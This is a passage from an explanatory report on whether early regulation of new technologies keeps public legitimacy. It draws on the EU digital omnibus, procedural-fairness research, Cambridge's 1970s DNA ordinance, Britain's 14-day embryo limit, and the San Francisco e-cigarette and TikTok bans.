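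Someone who spends five seconds on each of five consent banners a day loses about two and a half hours a year. Like disaster prevention, the banners have an invisible benefit, but unlike a levee, they interrupt voters several times a day.

People can be tired of consent banners without objecting to the right to privacy. The banners may annoy them by interrupting their reading or by making it harder to refuse than to accept. Only the second complaint calls for stricter enforcement, and a poll that asked only whether the GDPR was annoying would not separate the two.

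### The digital omnibus

The Commission proposed to reduce such costs in November 2025 with its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to many laws. The AI part, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The data part is not yet law. National governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). The European Parliament plans to settle its own in February 2027, and the two sides can start to negotiate only after that.

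The table compares the Commission's plan with the governments' position, based mainly on the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the details that identify a person.

| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Governments, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymised data | Not personal data for a company that cannot identify the people | Definition of personal data unchanged, but new rules on pseudonymised data |
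| Training AI on personal data | Allowed without consent as a "legitimate interest", with conditions | Also allowed, with a right to object |
| Cookie choices | One setting in the browser, which websites must respect | No browser setting, but more cookies that need no consent |
| Asking again after a choice | Not for six months | Not for four months |

Supporters call the package a repair. The Commission says its amendments are technical and preserve the same protection of fundamental rights at a lower cost. It estimates savings of at least €5 billion by 2029 (European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*), including about €1 billion a year, or a little over €2 per resident. IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, on the need to remove "regulatory clutter".

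Aura Salla, one of the two members steering the package through Parliament, calls for real deregulation, arguing that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The Swedish business federation accuses the governments of backing away from simplification in their version of the package (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*).

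Opponents call the package a retreat, and they object most to the rules on AI. Requiring consent would give people a say before a company trains a model on their data, whereas a right to object helps only those who know about the training. The privacy group noyb accuses governments of planning a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies (noyb's *KI*). KIberblick points out that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, so the proposal would mainly settle a legal dispute in their favour rather than create a new practice. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected instead that the GDPR should not contain special rules for one technology.

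Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports that the Commission proposed the changes without a full impact assessment. The article covers a trade union institute's study, which concluded that the changes would weaken workers' data rights. In Duffy (2026), *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, the campaign group LobbyControl blames a massive lobbying effort by large technology companies for the changes, with support from Germany and Ireland. Marina Kaljurand, who shares responsibility for the package with Salla, says she will not compromise on data protection. The two are working through more than 1,500 amendments.

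Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, falls between the two camps, finding that a few of the provisions simplify the law but a larger number would work against the Commission's own aims. The dispute over cookies supports him. The browser setting would have addressed ordinary people's actual complaint. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, calls it the only proposal in the package that was not primarily for companies, and reports that the governments moved to delete it after intensive lobbying. Germany and France had warned that it could hurt the European economy. The longer list of exempt cookies would remove some banners, but partly by letting websites do more without asking.

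If the governments' version becomes law, people will keep many of the banners and lose some of the protection. The Commission's proposal, as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, justified new cookie rules by the public's "consent fatigue". That fatigue is a reason to change the banners, but it does not show that people want companies to train AI on their data without asking.

Germany's push to loosen data protection rules is striking, given its history. In July its coalition proposed exempting small and medium-sized companies, about 99 percent of German firms, from the rules (Dachwitz's *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* (2026)). According to Ströbele Romero, Germany pressed a similar idea on the other EU governments, though observers thought it had little chance. In the end Germany voted against the common position, as did Austria and Estonia.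 In December its cabinet agreed on the outlines of a reform to unify domestic supervision and ease the burden on companies (Bundesregierung's *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht im Kabinett*).

### Americans without a general law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Congress has passed laws for particular sectors, such as health care, and in 2024 ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, but broader bills have stalled. California and other states have passed their own laws.

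In the Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), 72 percent of the 5,101 US adults surveyed wanted more regulation of what companies may do with people's data, and 7 percent wanted less. More regulation had the support of 68 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats. Like the polls on AI, this one did not mention any drawbacks of regulation, and people who have lived without a general data protection law cannot know which parts of one would irritate them. About 73 percent felt they had little or no control over the data that companies collect about them. This figure is not directly comparable with Europe's, which looks better, because the questions offered different answers. Europeans also felt no more in control after the GDPR than before it.

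### Has the law lost its standing?

The GDPR has imposed a daily burden on people, and their sense of control did not improve. But awareness of the law has grown, and people still bring many complaints under it. None of these surveys asked whether people think the law deserves to be followed, so nobody can say whether the banners have damaged its legitimacy.

Support has fallen most clearly among governments and businesses. The first laws mostly burdened public agencies, but the GDPR burdens nearly every company in Europe, and companies can lobby. Still, all but three governments backed a position that keeps the definition of personal data. The European data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the Commission's version "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

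If Parliament restores the browser setting in 2027 and it survives the negotiations, researchers could use the change as an experiment, asking Europeans what they think of the GDPR before and after most of the banners disappear.

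## Does the way an early rule is made matter more than its timing?

Many researchers who study legitimacy would blame the West German census boycott on the procedure behind the census. In their view, people judge a rule mainly by who decided it, how they decided, and whether they listened to those affected, and less by when it was made. If this is right, a government that regulates before anyone is hurt can make up for having no victims to point to by deciding fairly.

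### Why a fair hearing might be enough

The leading theory comes from the American psychologist Tom Tyler. Tyler and Mentovich include a hearing, neutrality, respect and trust among the elements of procedural fairness. Trust means that officials should give people reason to believe in their motives. People who think officials have met these standards feel more obliged to obey, even when the decision goes against them. Tyler and Mentovich also cite research in which such values influenced compliance more than people's estimates of the risk of punishment did.

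Tyler's best-known evidence comes from Chicago, where he interviewed 1,575 residents in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. Some had dealt with the police or the courts in the meantime. Those who felt officials had treated them fairly came away with a better opinion of legal authority, whether or not they got what they wanted.

In a 1990 laboratory experiment, Allan Lind and two colleagues tested whether people think a procedure is fairer when they can voice an opinion, even if it cannot influence the decision. They gave 179 students a task with a target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

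Lind later co-wrote *Perceived Fairness and Regulatory Policy*, a review for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to the review, people see a procedure as fair mainly when they have a say, are treated with respect and are given an explanation. It also warns that people react very badly when they discover that a seemingly fair procedure was a sham.

Much of this research is about people who meet officials face to face, but most people never attend a hearing about a new technology and at best read about one. In the Austrian experiment on phone masts, reading that local authorities wanted residents to have a say lowered trust.

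### Eight citizens and a laboratory

Scientists agreed among themselves to the recombinant DNA moratorium of the early 1970s. When Harvard later planned a laboratory for such research at P3, the third of four containment levels, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own debate. Some Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and in June 1976 Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with the university for years, called public hearings.

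Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*. Residents picketed with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation" (Cambridge Day, 2026). In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to *Current Opinion* by Science for the People, a group that had campaigned against the laboratory. The council later extended the moratorium, which lasted until February 1977.

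The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the review board. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral members because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of experts because the scientists were divided and some had an interest in the research. He chose residents instead, including a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse who was also a social worker, and a former mayor. The board was not entirely neutral, since it included a sociologist aligned with Science for the People, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler's (2025) history of the city's rules.

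The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It modelled itself on a court and, according to Scheffler, wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. It then decided unanimously that P3 research could go ahead.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which the city council passed 9 to 0, went somewhat beyond the federal guidelines. It required laboratories to use a weakened strain of bacteria for P3 work, train their staff, monitor workers for escaped organisms, and include a community representative on their safety committees. It also banned the most hazardous experiments. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

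Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that the board won praise from George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and from his colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported it. Wald credited the board with "sober judgement" even though it had rejected his position. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Mayor Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and voted for the ordinance anyway, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition to it.

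Scientists also lost some freedom to do research. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained to his university that the city forbade experiments the federal guidelines allowed. Harvard biologists borrowed space at other institutions until their own laboratory was ready. Scheffler's account gives no sign that they defied the ordinance, but they may have complied to avoid the penalties rather than out of a sense of obligation.

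The ordinance also attracted business. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge to neighbouring communities because "the battle […] has been fought" there. By then the oversight committee was losing members, and the council had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978. Biogen helped the city write a new version. At the hearings on it, a former member of the review board said that her neighbours were very frightened, but when Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no citizen came to object.

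A fair procedure may explain this change, but so may the city's need for money. Cambridge had lost much of its industry, and a 1980 state law limited property taxes. Before a public hearing in 1982, Vellucci reportedly told the head of another biotechnology company, "I'm going to roast you [...] but don't worry I want you here." The research has caused no known public health crisis since then, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) asserts that residents feel protected by the process and now argue with laboratories about nuisance and housing, but the department helps run that process and cites no survey.

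### Everyone can count to 14

Britain's early rule on embryo research had to settle a moral dispute more than a safety question. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in 1978. The government appointed a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to advise on whether to allow IVF and embryo research. Its members included two obstetricians and a leading developmental biologist, but many were not scientists, and it took evidence from many non-scientific organisations.

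In 1984 the Warnock committee recommended allowing IVF under a licensing authority and making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, roughly when it starts to develop a spinal cord and nervous system. In a 2017 essay, Warnock conceded that the number was partly arbitrary and could have been slightly different. She defended a fixed number because "everyone can count up to 14", while a limit based on the embryo's development would have let a defendant argue that a particular embryo was growing unusually slowly.

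Many of the vocal opponents had religious objections to experimenting on embryos and then destroying them, so for them the harm began on the first day. In public, they mainly argued that scientists would soon disregard any limit Parliament set, as opponents believed had happened with late abortions. The government moved slowly. According to a 1991 commentary in IDS Mannheim's text archive, it held a second consultation in 1986 before publishing its own proposals. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990.

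Warnock gave two explanations for the law's passage, one based on the procedure and the other on the content of the rule. In the 2017 essay, she argued that Parliament would never have agreed if the ideas had come from scientists alone, because members suspected that scientists would do anything for knowledge. In an interview that BioEdge excerpts, she called the 14-day limit "the only reason" the law got through. She had a stake in both explanations because she chaired the committee.

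The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Key Messages* describes the limit as still in force in 2026 and widely adopted abroad, and Highfield, in *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*, counted 12 countries that had written it into law. In 2016 researchers who had kept an embryo alive for 13 days destroyed it to comply. The rest of the Act has drawn more criticism. *The changing face of IVF regulation* (2014) mentions several legal challenges and a parliamentary committee that found the Act outdated.

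But for 26 years the limit, like the Swiss ban on GM crops, took nothing away from anyone. Before 2016 nobody had kept a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than nine days. Warnock admitted that opponents could now say the rule had survived only because no one was able to break it. Scientists had persuaded her that even two or three more days would teach them a lot, but she wanted to keep the limit for the time being because changing it so soon would confirm the opponents' prediction. The current calls for reform are a test of whether scientists and the public still accept the limit when it restricts research.

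### Whom do people trust to decide?

Surveys can show whether people's opinion of a rule depends on their opinion of who makes it. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Respondents rated their trust in government, AI companies and AI technologies, and how dangerous they thought AI was. They also gave their views on slowing AI development and banning certain kinds of advanced AI.

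The table shows how much support changed with each factor when the other factors and characteristics such as age and politics stayed the same. Changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| One standard deviation more of... | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No significant change |
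| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |

Trust in government goes with more support for regulation, but only among people who are alike in other respects. Without adjusting for those differences, its correlation with support for slowing AI is about −0.05, which is practically zero, because people who trust the government also tend to trust companies and AI. In the model that leaves out perceived risk, trust in government has an effect of 0.23, trust in companies −0.27, and trust in AI −0.37. A person one standard deviation above average on trust in government is typically 0.50 above average on trust in companies and 0.39 on trust in AI, so the combined effect is 0.23 − (0.27 × 0.50) − (0.37 × 0.39), or about −0.05. Raising people's trust in institutions generally would therefore do little to increase support.

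Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI or can enforce rules on it, so the measure partly captures belief that regulation would work. A bigger problem for the procedural view is that perceived risk mattered at least three times as much as trust in government. In the seven-country experiment on AI rules, a rule's purpose swayed people far more than whether governments or companies wrote it. Support seems to depend more on what people think a rule is for and how dangerous they find the technology than on who is in charge. Neither study measured legitimacy, which is where procedure should matter most.

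People would like scientists to have a large role in decisions about climate technologies. Fritz, Losi and colleagues (2025), in *Between inflated expectations and inherent distrust*, surveyed 22,222 people in 22 countries and held 44 focus groups about removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting sunlight. Respondents rated their trust in five kinds of actor on a six-point scale, and scientists scored well in every country. In more than half the countries, participants wanted experts to take a more active part in decisions. In places such as Austria, Germany and Poland, this preference went along with distrust of politicians.

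Fritz and colleagues report that the participants wanted experts to be open, free of conflicts of interest and willing to weigh risks and benefits objectively. These conditions may reconcile the participants' view with those of Sullivan, who kept the disputing scientists off his board, and Warnock, who thought scientists alone would have failed. Sullivan doubted that Cambridge's biologists could meet the last two conditions. People may want a decision to be made by whoever has the least to gain from it, which could be a panel of scientists for solar geoengineering and a panel of neighbours for a university laboratory.

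### Hearings that made things worse

Cambridge and the Warnock committee are famous because they ended well, so they are weak evidence of how often consultation works. In both cases the rule also let most of the research continue, and scientists might have accepted such a mild rule from any authority.

Somerville, the city next to Cambridge, had a very different hearing. The city had no rules on recombinant DNA when a new company, the Genetics Institute, sought to open a laboratory there in late 1980. In a letter to the city, the company blamed earlier fears on "left wing radicals" and selfish politicians. Its founder, the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne, offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. Scheffler writes that the 200 residents who came to a meeting in early 1981 were unimpressed. One alderman asked how people in Somerville should feel if scientists themselves had been frightened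 five years earlier. The aldermen refused to issue a permit and seemed ready to consider a complete ban, so the company gave up on the site.

Contempt may have hardened the opposition in Somerville, as the theory of procedural fairness would predict. But the theory could explain any failure if hearings were judged fair or unfair by whether they calmed or angered people. A proper test would have to rate the fairness of the procedure before anyone knew the result.

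Britain's "GM Nation?" debate of 2003 is harder to dismiss as a bad procedure. The government paid for it and an independent board ran it. The debate included more than 600 public meetings and drew about 37,000 completed questionnaires, most of them hostile to GM crops. People who go to such meetings usually have strong opinions already, so the organisers also recruited 77 ordinary people to discuss the subject, study it for two weeks and meet again. They became more willing to see possible benefits for medicine and poor countries, but their doubts about growing the crops grew stronger. In 2004 the government rejected a general ban and agreed in principle to one GM maize, with conditions, but its maker dropped the crop within weeks.

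Learning more does not always push people towards opposition, as the British dialogue on solar geoengineering showed. Consultation can help people form an opinion, but it may not be the one the organiser expects. The public also had less power over decisions in "GM Nation?" than in Cambridge. The Cambridge council had stopped the riskier research while its board deliberated, and it adopted nearly everything the board recommended. British ministers promised only to take the debate into account.

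Timing also affected how fair the procedures could be. Cambridge's board met before any biotechnology company had invested in the city, when a ban was a real possibility. Somerville's residents first heard about recombinant DNA from a company that had already chosen its building, and Alameda's residents were in a similar position. Collingridge's dilemma applies to hearings too. A government that waits for proof of harm can still hold a respectful hearing, but the public may have little left to decide.

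## Does it matter if a more harmful neighbour is left unregulated?

Procedural fairness includes the absence of favouritism. Even if a government consults everyone, people may suspect favouritism when it restricts a new product while a similar and more dangerous one stays on sale. In 2019, San Francisco banned the sale of e-cigarettes, whose long-term effects were not yet known, but let shops keep selling ordinary cigarettes.

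### An accusation about motives

The complaint arises when a government restricts one technology because it might cause some harm, but leaves alone a neighbouring technology (one similar in use or risk) that has already caused it. Critics argue that officials who really wanted to prevent the harm would have started with the neighbour. They conclude that the rule is either arbitrary or captured, meaning it serves an interest with influence over the regulator, such as the neighbour's manufacturer.

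This conclusion does not strictly follow. The government may have no legal power over the neighbour, may think its benefits are greater, or may expect a ban on something millions of people already use to fail. But these reasons are harder to see than the inconsistency.

Critics often also object that people who lose the new product will go back to the older, more dangerous one. This objection is about whether the rule is wise. The charge of arbitrariness or capture does more damage to legitimacy because it implies that officials used their powers for a purpose they did not admit.

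Early rules are especially open to the charge that they ignore a more harmful neighbour. Officials regulating a product that has already hurt people can point to the victims and need not compare it with anything else. When the harm is speculative, their best argument is that this kind of harm is worth preventing even if it may never happen, and that argument applies even more strongly to a neighbouring technology that certainly causes it.

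Most early rules will also leave a more harmful neighbour unregulated, because Collingridge's dilemma makes it hard to withdraw older products that have worse records but many loyal users. Swiss law permits the import of genetically modified feed that Swiss farmers may not grow, and under Florida law a person can face prison for releasing a kilogram of particles while coal plants emit sulphur by the ton.

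### Salmon, herring and cartoons

Officials and judges have taken the complaint seriously for decades. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets conditions for precautionary measures, though only as general guidance. One condition is consistency, which means that a measure against a poorly understood risk should be comparable in nature and scope to measures already taken in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete. The Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protection for their own industries.

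The World Trade Organization's rules on food safety and animal health have more force. Canada used them to challenge Australia's ban on fresh, chilled and frozen salmon, which Australia defended as a precaution against fish diseases. Some of the diseases had never been detected in the kind of salmon at issue. Australia also allowed imports of herring for bait and live ornamental fish, although the evidence suggested they were at least as risky.

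The WTO's Appellate Body treated this arbitrary difference as a "warning signal", not proof, that the ban was a disguised trade restriction. It also found that Australia had no adequate risk assessment, and that the final report had reversed, without explanation, a 1995 draft's recommendation to admit the salmon under certain conditions. The judges who first heard the case suspected that the salmon industry had applied pressure. Australia lost, and the ruling took effect in November 1998, according to DFAT's *Australia*, the foreign ministry's summary of the dispute.

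The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar inference in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors. It admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, but argued that legislators could predict one from competing studies. California had not restricted cartoons, though its main expert had acknowledged that the games' effects were about as large as those of television violence and that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effects.

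The majority called the law "wildly underinclusive" and held that this alone was enough to defeat it, because such a gap raises doubts about whether a government is pursuing its stated aim or disfavouring a particular speaker. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law was invalid, but because its wording was too vague, and he objected to the comparison. He warned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one, and thought legislators might be better placed than judges to foresee its effects. His objection applies to many complaints that a more harmful neighbour is left unregulated, since the critic has to show that the two products are alike.

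### One step at a time

Lawmakers can reply that they have to start somewhere. In 1955 the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that regulated opticians but exempted sellers of ready-made glasses, because reform "may take one step at a time". In 1976 it let New Orleans remove newer pushcart vendors from the French Quarter while older ones stayed, reasoning that the city could reasonably assume the newer vendors had less to lose.

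The New Orleans argument is a good defence of early rules. Banning a product before people depend on it takes little away from them, whereas banning cigarettes would take something away from millions of addicted smokers. A government that insisted on regulating the most harmful product first might never regulate any.

But this defence is much weaker if the neighbour is never regulated. A promise to regulate it later is easy to make, and the public has to wait to see whether it is kept. Once the new product has gone, the neighbour's manufacturer also has one fewer competitor and more money to fight regulation.

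These American cases came out differently because judges apply different standards. They usually accept any reasonable ground for a business regulation, but a law that restricts speech because of its content must meet a far stricter test. A court's ruling is therefore weak evidence of how ordinary people react to the same inconsistency.

### Do people notice?

No study that tests the complaint directly seems to exist. The nearest research concerns other kinds of consistency, or fairness in general.

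*Being consistent matters* (Kaufmann, Ingrams and Jacobs, 2021) reports a survey experiment in which American participants read about a summons to serve on a federal jury. The versions differed in whether officials applied the rules consistently and whether the outcome was favourable. Participants perceived less red tape, meaning burdensome and pointless procedure, when officials were consistent. Consistency helped more when the outcome was favourable, whereas earlier research had suggested that fair treatment matters most to people who get an unfavourable outcome.

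That result is only indirect evidence about the complaint over neighbours. The experiment varied whether officials applied one procedure consistently, not whether a government treated two products alike. Red tape is also different from illegitimacy. In *Red Tape, Rule Legitimacy, and Public Service Motivation*, an experiment with Korean citizens, Ahn and Campbell (2022) treat the two as separate, though they expect a rule's legitimacy to affect whether it counts as red tape.

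*Do consistent government policies lead to greater meaningfulness and legitimacy on the front line?* (van Engen, Steijn and Tummers, 2019) reports an experiment that measured legitimacy. The 779 teachers who took part saw more consistent government policies as more legitimate, though the size of the effect depended on the policy and how much autonomy it left them. Teachers carry out education policy at work, so they are much more likely to notice an inconsistency than a voter who reads one headline about a ban.

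In a Finnish survey, people's acceptance of a rule was closely tied to how fair they thought it was. Nykänen, Räikkönen and colleagues (2025), in *Mainstreaming sustainable consumption through regulation*, asked 1,999 adults about four possible measures to reduce meat consumption. Respondents rated each measure from 1 to 7 for acceptance, fairness, effectiveness and intrusiveness. In the table, ratings of 5 to 7 count as acceptance and 1 to 3 as rejection.

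| Measure | Accept (%) | Neutral (%) | Reject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tax on the meat products most harmful to the environment | 35 | 22 | 44 |
| Less shelf space for meat in shops | 31 | 24 | 46 |
| Limit on meat consumption at half the current level | 27 | 20 | 53 |
| Ban on discount sales of meat | 25 | 22 | 53 |

Perceived fairness was by far the best predictor of acceptance. When the other ratings were equal, people who scored one standard deviation higher on fairness scored 0.73 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on acceptance, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 for effectiveness. Intrusiveness mattered even less. Trust in politicians seemed to affect acceptance mainly through perceived fairness, since people who trusted them more also thought the measures fairer.

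These figures probably exaggerate the influence of fairness. The question about acceptance was "How well do these actions align with your views and values?", and people who think a measure goes against their values are likely to call it unfair too. People answered both questions in the same survey, so the study cannot show which opinion came first. In *Providing fairness and effectiveness reasoning for obesity policies increases policy support* (2025), an Irish institute randomly assigned 1,353 people to receive arguments for the fairness or the effectiveness of 12 policies against obesity. Both kinds raised support only modestly. The most persuasive fairness arguments concerned respect for freedom of choice, which is different from treating products equally.

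The Finnish study is less relevant to this question than its figures suggest. The environmental damage from meat is well documented rather than speculative, and the study did not ask respondents to compare meat with anything the government had left unregulated. The relative popularity of the four measures may still be a clue. The most popular one placed the burden on the most harmful products, and the least popular one treated all meat alike. This fits the idea that people want burdens to match harm, although shoppers also have an obvious reason to dislike losing discounts.

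Even people who care about equal treatment may overlook inconsistent regulation when it suits them. In an experiment with 1,549 Americans, Baum, Meissner and Krasnova found that partisan self-interest partly explained support for stricter rules on targeted political advertising. Someone who dislikes a company or its customers may not mind that its rivals escape regulation.

### E-cigarettes in San Francisco

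In June 2019 San Francisco's supervisors voted unanimously to ban the sale of any e-cigarette that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not reviewed, which at the time meant all of them. Ordinary cigarettes remained on sale. Juul, the largest American e-cigarette manufacturer, was based in the city and paid for a ballot measure, Proposition C, that would have replaced the ban with milder restrictions. It warned that the ban would drive adults who had switched to vaping back to deadlier cigarettes. In November about 82 percent of voters rejected the measure, so the ban stayed in place.

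Some ethicists think it is unjust to restrict one product while leaving a more harmful one unregulated. Flanigan (2016), in *Double standards and arguments for tobacco regulation*, accepts that smoking shortens life by a decade on average but argues that defenders of strict nicotine laws hold nicotine products to tougher standards than other threats to autonomy, and the tobacco industry to tougher standards than other harmful industries. She would give up prohibitive laws. Others who dislike the same inconsistency would ban cigarettes as well. A government could therefore be consistent either by restricting the more harmful product or by lifting restrictions on the new one.

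Federal rules are open to a similar complaint. According to *Safer Solutions*, an article by the free-market think tank R Street, 491 new cigarettes have reached the American market by showing that they closely resemble products already on sale. Newer products such as e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches have to prove that they are appropriate for the protection of public health, which can take years and cost up to $100 million per product. Only 85 have succeeded. The counts do not show how many products applied by each route, and an imitation of an old cigarette adds little new danger. Still, cigarettes kill the most people and have the easier route to market.

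Inconsistency evidently did not cost the San Francisco ban its majority, but the vote is a poor test of the complaint for several reasons.

The harm no longer looked speculative by the time people voted. In the summer of 2019 doctors began reporting severe lung injuries among people who vaped, and by early November the authorities had counted more than 2,000 cases and 39 deaths. Investigators later traced most of the cases to an additive in illicit cannabis cartridges. Teenage vaping had also risen steeply. Many voters probably believed they were choosing between two products that had both hurt people.

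The effect of industry money is harder to judge. Juul put more than $10 million into the campaign but withdrew its support at the end of September, five weeks before the vote, leaving the measure's supporters without their main backer. The money may also have hurt their case, because Altria, which makes Marlboro cigarettes in the United States, owned 35 percent of Juul. A cigarette company therefore had a stake in defeating San Francisco's e-cigarette ban, although critics usually suspect such bans of helping cigarette companies.

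In an earlier vote, in June 2018, San Franciscans decided whether to keep a ban on flavoured tobacco, which covered menthol cigarettes as well as flavoured e-cigarettes. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds spent nearly $12 million against the ban, and 68 percent voted to keep it. If inconsistency put many voters off, the 2019 ban, which left most cigarettes on sale, should have done worse than the flavour ban, but it did 14 points better. The lung injuries and Juul's withdrawal could easily account for the difference, but the two results don't support the idea that voters punish inconsistency.

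Most San Franciscans neither smoked nor vaped, so they could approve the ban without giving anything up. Smokers who had switched to vaping were the most likely to feel the unfairness, but they were too few to affect the result. A rule can therefore win a majority vote and still suffer a serious loss of legitimacy among the minority who have to obey it.

### TikTok and the other apps

Many more people had something to lose from a ban on TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. It had 170 million American users. President Donald Trump first tried to ban it by executive order in 2020, but federal courts blocked the prohibitions because they exceeded his powers under the law he had used, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named ByteDance and TikTok and banned the app unless it was sold.

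The harm from TikTok was largely speculative. Officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain users' data or manipulate what users saw. The American Civil Liberties Union, quoted in lcbackerblog (2025), objected that the government had offered "only speculation about what might occur". American apps and data brokers collected similar information, and the United States had no general privacy law to restrict them.

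The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the objection that the TikTok law covered too little and upheld the law anyway. The Supreme Court then unanimously did the same. According to a case summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, the justices applied a less demanding test than in the video game case because the law targeted China's access to data, not what people said on the app. They thought TikTok's size and exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently, and that Congress did not have to solve the whole problem at once.

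Public support for a TikTok ban fell while the law was moving towards the courts. The Pew Research Center asked American adults four times whether they supported a government ban.

| Survey | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| Autumn 2023 | 38 | 27 | 35 |
| Summer 2024 | 32 | 28 | 39 |
| Early 2025 | 34 | 32 | 33 |

Support for banning TikTok fell from half of Americans in March 2023 to a third in 2025. The lighter regulation of other apps cannot by itself explain the drop, because those apps were no more regulated in 2023 than in 2025. It could have contributed only if more people started to think about the other apps and came to see the ban as unfair to TikTok, and Pew's question about the ban doesn't measure that.

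Party cues, the signals people take from politicians they support, better explain part of the fall. Trump, who had ordered the first ban, and Joe Biden, who signed the 2024 law, both later reconsidered, according to *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. Between the first survey and the last, support fell by 21 points among Republicans, from 60 to 39 percent, and by 13 points among Democrats, from 43 to 30. Republicans may have followed Trump, who came out against the ban in March 2024.

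But this explanation can account for only part of the drop, because 12 of the 16 points had gone by the autumn of 2023, months before Trump changed his position. Pew ran its first survey the same week that TikTok's chief executive testified at a hostile congressional hearing, so support may have been unusually high then and drifted back afterwards. More people were also unsure by the autumn, as one would expect once an issue leaves the news. Later, when a ban became likely, users had more reason to think about losing the app.

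TikTok spent heavily on lobbying and advertising and urged its users to contact Congress. This may have strengthened opposition, but it could not have caused the fall in support alone, since the company was already campaigning before the first survey.

There is a little evidence that some users made this comparison. In January 2025, days before the ban was due to take effect, hundreds of thousands of Americans joined RedNote, another Chinese social media app, and many of them openly mocked the law. If the danger was Chinese access to their data, RedNote posed the same danger, yet the government had not named the app. These users were a tiny share of TikTok's 170 million, and some were simply curious. But their move came closer to denying the law's legitimacy than telling a pollster they opposed it would have.

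The comparison with American apps is also less damaging to the case for the TikTok ban than it may seem. An American company may misuse data, but a foreign government cannot simply order it to hand the data over. Congress also went somewhat beyond TikTok in the same package of laws by barring data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive information to China and other designated adversaries, though few people seem to have noticed. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the ban after returning to office in January 2025, which probably did more to undermine the claim of an urgent danger than leaving the other apps unregulated did.

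| | San Francisco e-cigarette ban | TikTok ban |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | Cigarettes | Other apps that collect data |
| Was the neighbour's harm worse? | Clearly | Disputed, since the feared harm was foreign control |
| What people did or said | 82 percent voted to keep the ban | Support fell from 50 to 34 percent |
| Main rival causes | Lung injuries, teenage vaping, Juul's withdrawal and unpopularity | Party cues, fading attention, users' fear of losing the app |

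Of the two rules, the one with the more obviously harmful unregulated neighbour kept its support, while the other lost support. This suggests that leaving a more harmful neighbour unregulated seldom turns a majority against a rule unless many people also stand to lose from the rule. But two cases with so many other possible causes can't show that neighbours are irrelevant.

### How to test the complaint

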